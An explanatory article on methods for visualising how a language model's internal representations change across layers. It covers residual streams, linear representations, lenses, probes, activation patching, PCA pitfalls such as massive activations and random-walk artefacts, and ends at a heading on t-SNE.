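# Methods for visualising how a language model's internal representations change across layers

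## What a layer-by-layer picture of a language model shows

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most are transformers, which have a stack of similar processing blocks called layers. Each layer revises long lists of numbers, which are the model's internal representations. Training determines what these lists contain, and nobody specifies in advance what any number should stand for. Researchers who want to know what happens between the prompt and the answer therefore have to record the numbers and find a way to look at them.

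Researchers were visualising the internal states of neural networks before the transformer existed. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the states of a small recurrent network, work mentioned in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). PCA projects data onto the directions along which they vary most, and Elman used it to follow the path of the states as the network processed one word after another. In a transformer, researchers can follow the states across layers as well as across words, because every word has a separate state at every layer.

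### One prompt, from tokens to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" to explain transformers to newcomers. A model that knows the fact should continue with "Paris".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split varies from model to model: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token has a position in the sequence, and the model looks up a starting vector for it in a table, the embedding. From then on there is one running vector per token position, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention part brings in information from other positions, and then an MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) transforms what is now at that one position. In symbols:

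$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

$\ell$ is the layer, from 1 to $L$, and $t$ is the token position. The activation at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is $h_{\ell,t}$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $h_{0,t}$ is the starting vector from the embedding. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell,t}$ is the activation between the two parts. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part processes it.

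The attention term contains only positions 1 to $t$ because a position in this kind of transformer cannot use information from later ones. Information about "Eiffel" can therefore reach the activation at "Tower" but not the one at "The". In "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", the activations at "The" are identical at every layer, so their overlap in a plot is not evidence about how the model represents the two landmarks.

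*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Because layers only add to this vector, the activation after layer $\ell$ is the starting vector plus every attention and MLP output up to that point. Whatever one layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it.

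After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{L,t}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model makes this calculation at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The" and what follows "Eiffel". Only the prediction at the last position, "in", supplies the next word of the answer.

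Two properties of the residual stream affect any picture of it. First, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and adjust the model's matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A plot of coordinate 17 against coordinate 18 is therefore arbitrary in principle, but distances and angles stay the same under rotation. In practice, a few coordinates can take on enormous values, called massive activations, and dominate a plot. Second, *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that because every update is added with a weight of one, the vector gets larger with depth and each new update is smaller by comparison. In a plot of all layers, some of the spread between early and late layers may therefore reflect only the length of the vectors.

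The simple formula no longer covers every current model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel vectors per position. Learned weights mix these vectors between layers, and each layer receives a weighted combination of them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type to study it. In *Ablate and Rescue*, they write that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. A plot of such a model needs a caption that identifies its points as single streams, all the streams joined together, or the combined vector that enters a layer.

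Even one stream contains far too many numbers to read. A fairly modest model might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. For a sentence of 12 tokens, saving each activation once per layer gives 32 × 12 × 4,096 = 1,572,864 numbers, or about 1.57 million. Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a course page on the geometry of representations, gives 768 to 12,288 as the typical range of vector widths. With 12,288 numbers per vector and 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, the same sentence would produce about 14.2 million numbers. A two-dimensional plot reduces the smaller model's 384 activations to 768 numbers, and the methods differ mainly in which information they keep.

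### Directions, clusters and trajectories

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but ordinary geometric terms still have exact meanings in it.

A direction is a fixed way of moving through the space. The simplest way to find one that matches a property, according to the Northeastern course, is to take the average activation of texts that have the property and subtract the average activation of texts that lack it. A new activation's score is its dot product with this direction. In two dimensions, if positive film reviews average (3, 1) and negative ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages scores 4, so a new review at (2.5, 4), which scores 5, counts as positive. The review's second coordinate doesn't affect its score because the direction's second coordinate is 0.

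A cluster is a group of activations that lie closer to one another than to the rest. In the course's example, a plot of word activations has animals in one region and countries in another. A trajectory is the path of a single token position through the layers, from $h_{0,t}$ to $h_{L,t}$, with one point per layer. Elman's trajectories ran across successive words instead. Both kinds are still in use, so a plot of a trajectory needs to be labelled to show whether the layer or the word changes from one point to the next.

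The belief that concepts lie along directions goes back to work on word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that one direction represented gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but caution that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of such analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

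In its modern form the idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it compactly: an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. Barez and colleagues let each concept have a strength as well,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all concepts work this way, the weak version that some do.

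The architecture gives decent reasons to expect concepts to lie roughly along directions. Apart from normalisation, each part of a layer starts by applying a matrix to the residual stream and ends by adding a vector to it. These operations can easily detect or add a concept that lies along a direction. At the end of the model, each row of the unembedding matrix is also a direction, and a token's logit rises as the activation points further along that token's row. The mathematical results on this point apply only to the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

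Probe results also depend on which concept the probe is trained to recover. One experiment used a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to recover which squares held black pieces and which held white were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer, because the model encoded the board linearly in those terms rather than by colour.

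A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and models seem to encode many more concepts than that. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If so, a score along one direction includes small contributions from many others.

Some concepts need more than one dimension to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in circles at layer 7 of GPT-2-small. Any single direction through such a circle gives the same score to days on opposite arcs, so the order of the week shows up only in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it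 into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they can vary separately, while a weekday circle comes much closer to passing. The researchers accept that their circles are "linear" in one sense, since each lies in a flat, low-dimensional slice of the space. Other studies in Lee and colleagues' survey report spirals for numbers and for the periodic table.

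Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "are concepts linear?" is well defined only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. That seems right, and interpreting a cluster in a plot requires the same four details.

### Four methods, and what a model uses

Most layer-by-layer pictures come from one of four kinds of method. A two-dimensional plot, made with PCA or with the nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP, shows which activations are near each other. A lens uses a fixed map for each layer to turn an activation into scores over the vocabulary, and shows which words score highest. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations, and its accuracy shows whether a chosen property can be decoded from them. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, and shows whether the output depends on that activation.

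Lincroft and colleagues combined two of these in one example. A lens applied to the layer-20 activation at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. They then copied that activation into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The lens reading alone would not have shown whether the activation could change the prediction in this way.

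The example depends on the distinction between information that is present in an activation and information that the model uses. Information is present if someone can recover it from the numbers, and the model uses it if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. Plots, lenses and probes give evidence about whether information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. If removing some information leaves the output unchanged, the model may still have been using it, because it may have had a second copy.

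Representations with similar geometry can still function differently. Peng and colleagues set two streams in their multi-stream model to zero, then restored one of them. Restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, while restoring stream 1 repaired 67%, even though the two streams were relatively similar by a standard measure.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles of months and weekdays in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models compute with them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of how a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". They found the circle at the position of the month's name across the layers. But the model combines the two inputs at the last position in layer 18, and they could not reliably find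 a circle there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, they found ordinary base-10 addition. August is month 8, so the model adds six and eight to get 14, which later layers convert into February.

Their evidence for this comes from patching. When they took the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a patch. When they patched from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

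The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Feucht and colleagues dispute that the model adds by moving around the circle, but not that the circle exists or that the model converts its answer back into circular form. Still, a researcher who had only a PCA plot of that circle would very likely have guessed the wrong algorithm.

### What it means to say that a model works in stages

Many layer-by-layer pictures come with a claim that processing passes through stages, which are runs of neighbouring layers that do the same kind of work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes three stages using a method it introduced called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates the average effect of an activation on the words a model will produce, now or later. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's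 readings are mostly noise. In a middle band, they show concepts relevant to the task, including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, which the study calls the "motor" regime, they switch to the word the model is about to output.

Researchers usually give such boundaries as percentages of depth so they can compare models of different sizes. Barez and colleagues put the informative middle band at about 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Assuming the same proportions hold in a 32-layer model, the band would run from about layer 12 to layer 29.

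Claims that a model's layers form stages vary in strength, and evidence for the weakest does not establish the stronger ones. The weakest claim is that early, middle and late layers differ on average, which would be true even if every layer changed the activations by the same small amount. A stronger claim is that the change is concentrated at particular depths, so that two layers within a stage are more alike than two layers the same distance apart on either side of a boundary. The strongest claim is that the boundaries also fall at similar depths for other prompts and in other models.

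## Collecting activations and drawing a PCA plot

A PCA plot takes only a few lines of code, but the result depends mostly on earlier decisions about which texts to run, which activations to save, and how to treat vectors with far larger norms than the others.

### Texts, token positions and capture points

In a typical exercise from a Northeastern University course, students choose 20 to 30 puns and as many sentences without puns, run each through a model and save the residual stream at the final token. They then draw a PCA plot for each of layers 5, 15 and 25, with puns in one colour and the other sentences in another. If the colours separate at layer 15, that would suggest the model represents humour by that layer, but they could also separate because the puns are shorter or end in different punctuation. The best way to avoid this problem is to use pairs of texts that differ only in the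 property of interest.

The final position is popular because it is the only one that can contain information from the whole text, but its activation depends heavily on which token comes last. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 450 prompts with and without a closing question mark. The cosine similarity they tracked through the layers (the cosine of the angle between two activations) fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with the question mark and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it. They removed the final punctuation in their other analyses.

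Averaging activations over all positions reduces the last token's influence, but one very long vector can dominate the average. If the first token's activation has length 1,000 and the other 49 each have length 10, the first contributes a vector of length 20 to the average, and the other 49 together contribute one of length at most 9.8.

Averages also hide some of what a layer does. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, averaged the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, over all positions that come just before a given vocabulary token. An affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector) missed about 3% of a layer's effect on these averages, compared with 17% of its effect on individual activations. Averages over few examples are noisy too. The noise was 40% of the typical distance between tokens for a token that occurred five times,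 and 2% for tokens with more than a thousand occurrences.

Plotting every token position gives the most points, but they aren't independent, because tokens from one document share its topic and style. If the tokens come from only a few documents, clusters in the plot may simply show which document each token came from. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 96 long documents through eight trained models and measured how far each document's average activation lay from the average of the others, relative to the spread within the document. This separation grew quickly in the early layers and slowly after that.

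The next choice is where inside each layer to record. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, used six capture points:

| Capture point | Symbol | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normalised input to attention | $\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell-1,t})$ | The rescaled vector that the attention part receives |
| 2. Attention output | $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ | Only what attention adds |
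| 3. Residual stream after attention | $h'_{\ell,t}$ | The running total halfway through the layer |
| 4. Normalised input to the MLP | $\mathrm{norm}(h'_{\ell,t})$ | The rescaled vector that the MLP part receives |
| 5. MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ | Only what the MLP adds |
| 6. Residual stream after the MLP | $h_{\ell,t}$ | The running total at the end of the layer |

Points 3 and 6 are running totals, so neighbouring layers will look alike there even if their own contributions have nothing in common. Points 2 and 5 show those contributions separately. At points 1 and 4, normalisation has removed most of the differences in length between vectors. Many current models use RMSNorm, which turns a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates into $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, giving every vector length $\sqrt{d}$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale.

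The embedding and the last layer's output need separate treatment. Some software returns the last layer's activation after the model's final normalisation, which can make the trajectory jump at its last point for reasons unrelated to the last layer. Song and colleagues left out both the embedding and the last layer's output because they are closely tied to the vocabulary. If a model has several residual streams, the choice of stream also matters. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined a four-stream model in which most of the tracked features were concentrated in one stream in the early layers and in a different one from layer 4 onward. A plot of either stream alone could therefore miss much of the model's processing.

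Each saved vector needs a record of its text, token, position, layer, capture point and group, because these are hard to recover afterwards. Limited storage can also make it necessary to shrink the vectors. Saving all six capture points for 64 texts of 2,048 tokens, in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, takes about 206 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Ning and colleagues used PCA to reduce such vectors to 512 numbers before plotting, which would cut the total to about 26 gigabytes. They measured vector lengths on the original vectors.

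### Long vectors and massive activations

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance. Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so multiplying every vector in a layer by ten multiplies the layer's variance by a hundred. Suppose an early and a late layer have the same pattern of activations, but the late layer's vectors are ten times longer. The late layer then supplies 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance within the two layers, and the early layer has little effect on a joint PCA.

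Real differences can be larger than that. Liu and colleagues report an average length of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31, which amounts to a ten-thousandfold difference in squared length. They attribute these figures to Llama-3.2-1B, but that model has only 16 layers, so the numbers probably come from a larger one. How fast the length grows depends on the updates. If a layer adds the update $u$ to the vector $h$, then

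$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \lVert u\rVert^2$$

If every update had the same length and were perpendicular to $h$, the squared length of $h$ would rise by a constant amount per layer, so its length would grow only as the square root of depth. Liu and colleagues found roughly exponential growth, which requires the updates to get longer as $h$ does.

Massive activations can distort a plot even within one layer. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions", coordinates that take extremely large values in GPT-2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits them with the first such finding. These coordinates can make activations look alike even when their other coordinates are very different. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

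In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values up to 100,000 times larger than others, confined to a few tokens as well as a few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. The values hardly changed with the input, and the researchers concluded that the model needs them as fixed bias terms.

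Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early parts of the network add these values to the residual stream, and one or a few late parts cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 adds them and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, layer 7 adds them and layers 35 and 36 cancel them. For almost any text, a plot of all layers that includes the first token can therefore show an early jump, a long stretch with little movement and a late jump, which readers could easily mistake for three stages of processing.

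*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrowed the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP. Researchers disagree somewhat about how avoidable these activations are. The 2026 study of Llama and Qwen models found that a different normalisation design could suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate protected channel for the answer, but the massive activations reappeared inside that channel. It seems safest to assume that an unfamiliar model has them and to check the vector lengths at each position before plotting.

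There are four common remedies, and each one also removes something that might matter:

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first few tokens and any others with extreme lengths | Massive activations at particular tokens | The plot gives no evidence about those tokens |
| Scale each activation to length 1 | Growth with depth and differences between tokens | Any information in the length disappears, and one huge coordinate can still dominate the direction |
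| Standardise each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Rogue dimensions | Coordinates that barely vary count as much as the rest, and angles change |
| Centre each layer by subtracting its average activation | The overall shift from layer to layer | The path of the average activation disappears |

Removing outlier tokens before standardising preserves the variation among ordinary tokens. Suppose a coordinate varies by about 1 across 999 ordinary tokens but equals 1,000 at the first token. Its standard deviation is then about 32, so standardising with the first token included shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.03. Song and colleagues discarded the first few tokens of each document, then any others whose activation vectors were much longer than the document's median.

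### How PCA finds its axes

Take four activations with two coordinates each: (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4). PCA starts by subtracting their average, (5, 3), which leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These centred activations form the rows of a matrix $\hat X$. The next step is to calculate the covariance matrix, which holds each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariance between coordinates elsewhere:

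$$C = \frac{1}{n}\hat X^\top \hat X = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors $v_k$ of $C$, the directions that $C$ scales without turning, so $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$. Here the first component is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 4, and the second is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 1. Software usually gets the same result from a singular value decomposition of $\hat X$, without calculating $C$.

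The dot product of a centred activation with a component gives the activation's position on that axis. The first activation is at (2.83, 0) and the third is at (0, 1.41). Component $k$ explains a share $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the total variance, so the first axis explains 4/5, or 80%, and the second explains 20%.

One large value can dominate the first principal component. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the same four activations, with a value of 100 for the first and 0 for the others. The first component then explains 99.9% of the variance, and the other three activations nearly coincide along it.

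Skipping the first step, centring, also changes the plot. PCA then finds the direction in which the points lie furthest from the origin, which is often roughly the direction of their average. For the original four points, this direction is about (0.85, 0.53), while their average points along (0.86, 0.51). The PCA direction accounts for 97% of the points' total squared distance from the origin. Centred PCA uses distance from the average instead, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

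With thousands of coordinates, two axes usually leave a lot out. Song and colleagues measured how many directions the tokens of a document effectively vary along, using the participation ratio

$$\frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions. In the toy example it is 25/17, or about 1.5. In the later layers of the eight trained models, the typical value was 117. If the variance were spread evenly over 117 directions, a two-dimensional plot would show less than 2% of it. Real spectra are uneven, and the share shown is usually higher. Because that share varies from plot to plot, the axis labels should include the percentage of variance each component explains.

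A high percentage of variance explained doesn't guarantee that the axes mean anything. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line tracing a dinosaur's outline. The components describe the first dataset well but don't capture the separate clouds in the second or the outline in the third.

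### One fit for all layers or one for each

A plot of several layers can use one PCA fitted to all the activations together or a separate PCA for each layer. Fitting each layer separately gives it its own best two axes. This is a reasonable way to check whether two groups of texts separate at a given layer, but positions can't be compared between panels.

PCA plots fitted separately at each layer are hard to compare because PCA's axes are not unique. If $v$ is a principal component, so is $-v$, and the software's choice between them is arbitrary. A cluster on the left at layer 10 may therefore appear on the right at layer 11 even if the activations have not changed. When two components explain almost the same variance, a small change in the data can also swap them or rotate both within their plane. An animation of these plots can show large movements that may come entirely from changes in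 the axes.

Procrustes alignment removes flips and rotations within the plotted plane. Let $A$ and $B$ contain the two-dimensional positions of the same texts, in the same order, at two layers. The method finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings $B$ as close as possible to $A$:

$$\min_Q \lVert A - BQ\rVert^2, \qquad B^\top A = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q = UV^\top$$

The second expression is a singular value decomposition, and the third gives $Q$. If $B$ is just $A$ with its horizontal axis reversed, $Q$ reverses it back and no movement remains. Alignment also removes any real rotation of the activations. It can't help when a different component has moved into the top two, because the two panels then show different planes of the original space.

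A shared fit avoids all of this by using the same axes for every layer, but those axes may capture little of the variance in some layers. This happened in Quemy's study, even though Quemy centred each layer and divided it by its typical radius to keep the later layers from dominating the fit. Sixteen shared components kept 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at layer 0, compared with 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. A two-dimensional plot would keep even less, so layer 0 might look like a tight cluster simply because the axes miss most of its spread.

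Projection can also make a layer's effect look nonlinear when it is affine. Quemy built an artificial version of the data in which every layer's effect was affine. When projected to 16 dimensions, this data looked almost as nonlinear as the real data, mainly because the cloud of activations was curved.

Showing movement between layers requires a shared PCA fit, along with the percentage of variance that the axes keep at each layer. A separate fit for each layer is usually better for showing separation within a layer. Panels that share axes should also share axis limits, because the plotting software may otherwise rescale a small change so that it looks large.

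### What Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo found in GPT-2 and LLaMa

Ning and colleagues applied most of these steps to two older models in a study published by ICLR Blogposts in 2026. The texts came from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa-7B. The paper identifies the first model as GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but numbers the model's layers from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so the plots probably come from the smallest GPT-2, which has 12.

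The researchers first measured vector lengths and found a large spike at the first position in both models. To test whether LLaMa's special start-of-text token was responsible, they ran every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an input. The vectors for the great majority of tokens became very long in the middle layers, so position seems to matter more than the token's identity. With the first position excluded, lengths rose gradually with depth, spiked in the last layer and dropped after the final normalisation.

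The plots of all layers use activations scaled to unit length, because the later layers dominated without scaling. An uncentred PCA was fitted to all the activations, and the plots show averages over either passages or positions. Both models showed a clear progression from layer to layer. Averaging over passages also preserved the differences between positions, which formed a wave within each of GPT-2's layers.

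They found that the outputs attention and MLPs add in the middle layers occupy clearly separate regions in PCA plots, a result they consider new. This held for both GPT-2 and LLaMa, with or without scaling the outputs to unit length. They defined the middle layers as 2–8 for GPT-2 and 6–27 for LLaMa, acknowledging that the boundaries were somewhat arbitrary. UMAP, which tries to keep near neighbours together, also separated the two kinds of output. The UMAP plots used individual outputs rather than averages, so averaging can't explain the separation.

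It is less clear what the separation means. Attention and MLP parts write to the residual stream through different matrices, and each may add a roughly constant vector regardless of the text. Uncentred PCA is especially sensitive to such vectors. Subtracting each part's average output in each layer before plotting would show whether anything else distinguishes the two. Without that check, the plots show that the outputs differ but not that attention and MLPs represent different kinds of information.

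To study position, they averaged the residual stream across passages and across the middle layers, reduced the result to six components and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, and earlier researchers had found that these vectors form a kind of helix. GPT-2's plots showed regular curves in every pair of components. LLaMa encodes position by rotating vectors within attention. Its plots had a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud of later ones, and this pattern disappeared in the later components. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tail came from the position encoding or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the preceding text gets longer.

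Ning and colleagues added an appendix of repeat runs after a reviewer questioned the stability of UMAP, which involves randomness. In each run, they fitted UMAP to a random 100,000 outputs and plotted a different 500,000. Attention and MLP outputs separated every time, but some of the LLaMa plots had a few distant outliers that squeezed everything else into a small area. Fitting to 500,000 outputs nearly always produced extreme outliers, which they couldn't eliminate in a full day of adjusting the settings.

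The researchers traced the outliers from one run by hand and found them in two of the first 15 passages. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 outputs, at a full stop. The other had 137, nearly all at a vertical bar and all from the attention part of layer 19. The outlier from the first passage had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with one of the vertical bars, which makes them almost perpendicular, yet UMAP had placed them almost on top of each other. The separation that the researchers cared about persisted across the repeated runs, but the closeness of these two points in the plot did not show that the outputs were similar.

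### The curves that a random walk produces

A path made of random steps also gives smooth curves under PCA, so the orderly progression through the layers needs a stronger test than repeating the run. The same caution applies to a similar result from Liu and colleagues, whose FlowLens method runs a single PCA on the final-token activations from all layers. In three Llama models, the points formed smooth curves in order of depth, which they took as evidence of structure in the residual stream.

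Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out why. A random walk adds a new random step at each point, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. Their dot products are then nearly the same in every walk, and the randomness drops out of the calculation. All that is left to shape the plot is the fact that each position is the sum of the steps so far. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the position on component $k$ at step $t$, and the share of variance that the component explains, are

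$$x_{t,k} \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component explains 60.8% of the variance and the second 15.2%. The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while along the second it moves away and comes back. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Higher components add more turns, and plotting any component against another gives a Lissajous curve. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

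Suppose a model's embedding and 32 layers give 33 points, joined by perpendicular steps of equal length. The first two principal components then account for 60.9% and 15.3% of the variance, and these shares would be almost the same with many more layers. A caption that reports 76% of the variance in two components is therefore no evidence that the layers follow a simple path.

The residual stream resembles such a walk because every layer adds an update to what is already there. The space has thousands of dimensions and the path only a few dozen steps, so unrelated updates would be nearly perpendicular. Each update could do precise and useful work, and the plot would look the same as long as the updates' directions had little in common. The updates also don't need to be equally likely to point in every direction, provided they can vary along many more directions than there are steps. If every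 update includes the same shift in one direction, that shift dominates the first principal component, and the other components still look like those of a walk. If later steps are longer than earlier ones, the late end of the curve stretches out.

A random walk alone produces this arch. In a 2025 blog post, *the purposeful drunkard*, Dmitry Vaintrob recalls seeing it in plots of layer-by-layer activations, where people had interpreted the first axis as something that develops with depth and the second as something that peaks in the middle layers and then returns to its starting level.

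Smoothness alone can have a similar effect. Maxwell Shinn's 2023 paper "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" showed that PCA finds wave-like components in data that change smoothly over time or space, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording discuss the result as a warning for neuroscience. GPT-2's waves across token positions could arise in the same way, since averages that change smoothly from one position to the next could produce regular curves without a helix, so the appearance of the PCA plot is not evidence enough for one.

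The formulas describe a single path, but most plots combine many prompts. If each prompt took its own independent steps, the arches would point in different directions and largely blur together. But part of each layer's update is common to all prompts, so the layer averages follow one shared path, and the comparison with a random walk applies to that path. The shared path may also explain why the first component in FlowLens correlated above 0.98 between prompts with and without a question mark, as it would if it mainly tracked depth or vector length.

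A trajectory plot needs null data for comparison, which are easy to generate. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) generates them for a different kind of path, the one an optimiser takes while adjusting a vector. It shuffles the real step lengths, gives each step a random direction and adds the steps up. For a model with 135 million parameters, explaining 99% of the variance took an average of 13.1 components for the real paths and 14.7 for the random ones, so most of the apparent simplicity was also present in random walks. For Llama-3.1-8B, it took 82.8 components for the real paths and 51.3 for the random ones, so the real paths were more complex than random walks.

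For layers, it makes sense to keep the step lengths in their original order, because steps are already known to grow with depth, and shuffling would remove that pattern. Several hundred null paths then need the same scaling, centring and PCA as the real one. If the real path bends more sharply than almost all of them, and does so at the same layer for held-out texts, the bend needs another explanation. A bend that fits the null may still be meaningful. One commenter on Vaintrob's post reported systems in which the turning points of these curves lined up with real transitions, but establishing such a match takes a second kind of measurement.

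Other measurements do show that trajectories differ from random walks. In a walk with independent steps, a token's position doesn't help to predict its next step. Quemy found that an affine map predicted 57–91% of the variation in the next step for the averaged activations of held-out tokens, depending on the layer. Midway through the network, simulated paths that drew fresh noise at every layer were also only about half as spread out as the real ones, apparently because real tokens keep individual differences from layer to layer.

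An untrained network is a stricter comparison than a random walk because it has the same architecture as a trained model but has learned nothing. Song and colleagues made 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights inside the layers of trained models with random numbers. They plotted how distinguishable the documents were against the number of directions in which tokens varied, instead of using PCA axes. The trained models entered a small region of this plot at a median of 11% of their depth and stayed there. Most untrained networks kept drifting towards representations that either hardly varied within a document or barely distinguished the documents. Some passed through the trained models' region on the way, so a single layer's position wasn't enough to tell the two kinds of network apart.

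## Drawing and reading a t-SNE or UMAP plot

When data vary along many directions, a PCA plot often shows little structure. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components explained 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot showed no useful structure. t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed many separate clusters, on topics such as video games and mathematics.

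t-SNE and UMAP move points around a plane until activations that are near neighbours in the full space are also close together in the plot. They give much less weight to longer distances. The resulting plots show clusters clearly but are easy to misread.

### How t-SNE places the points

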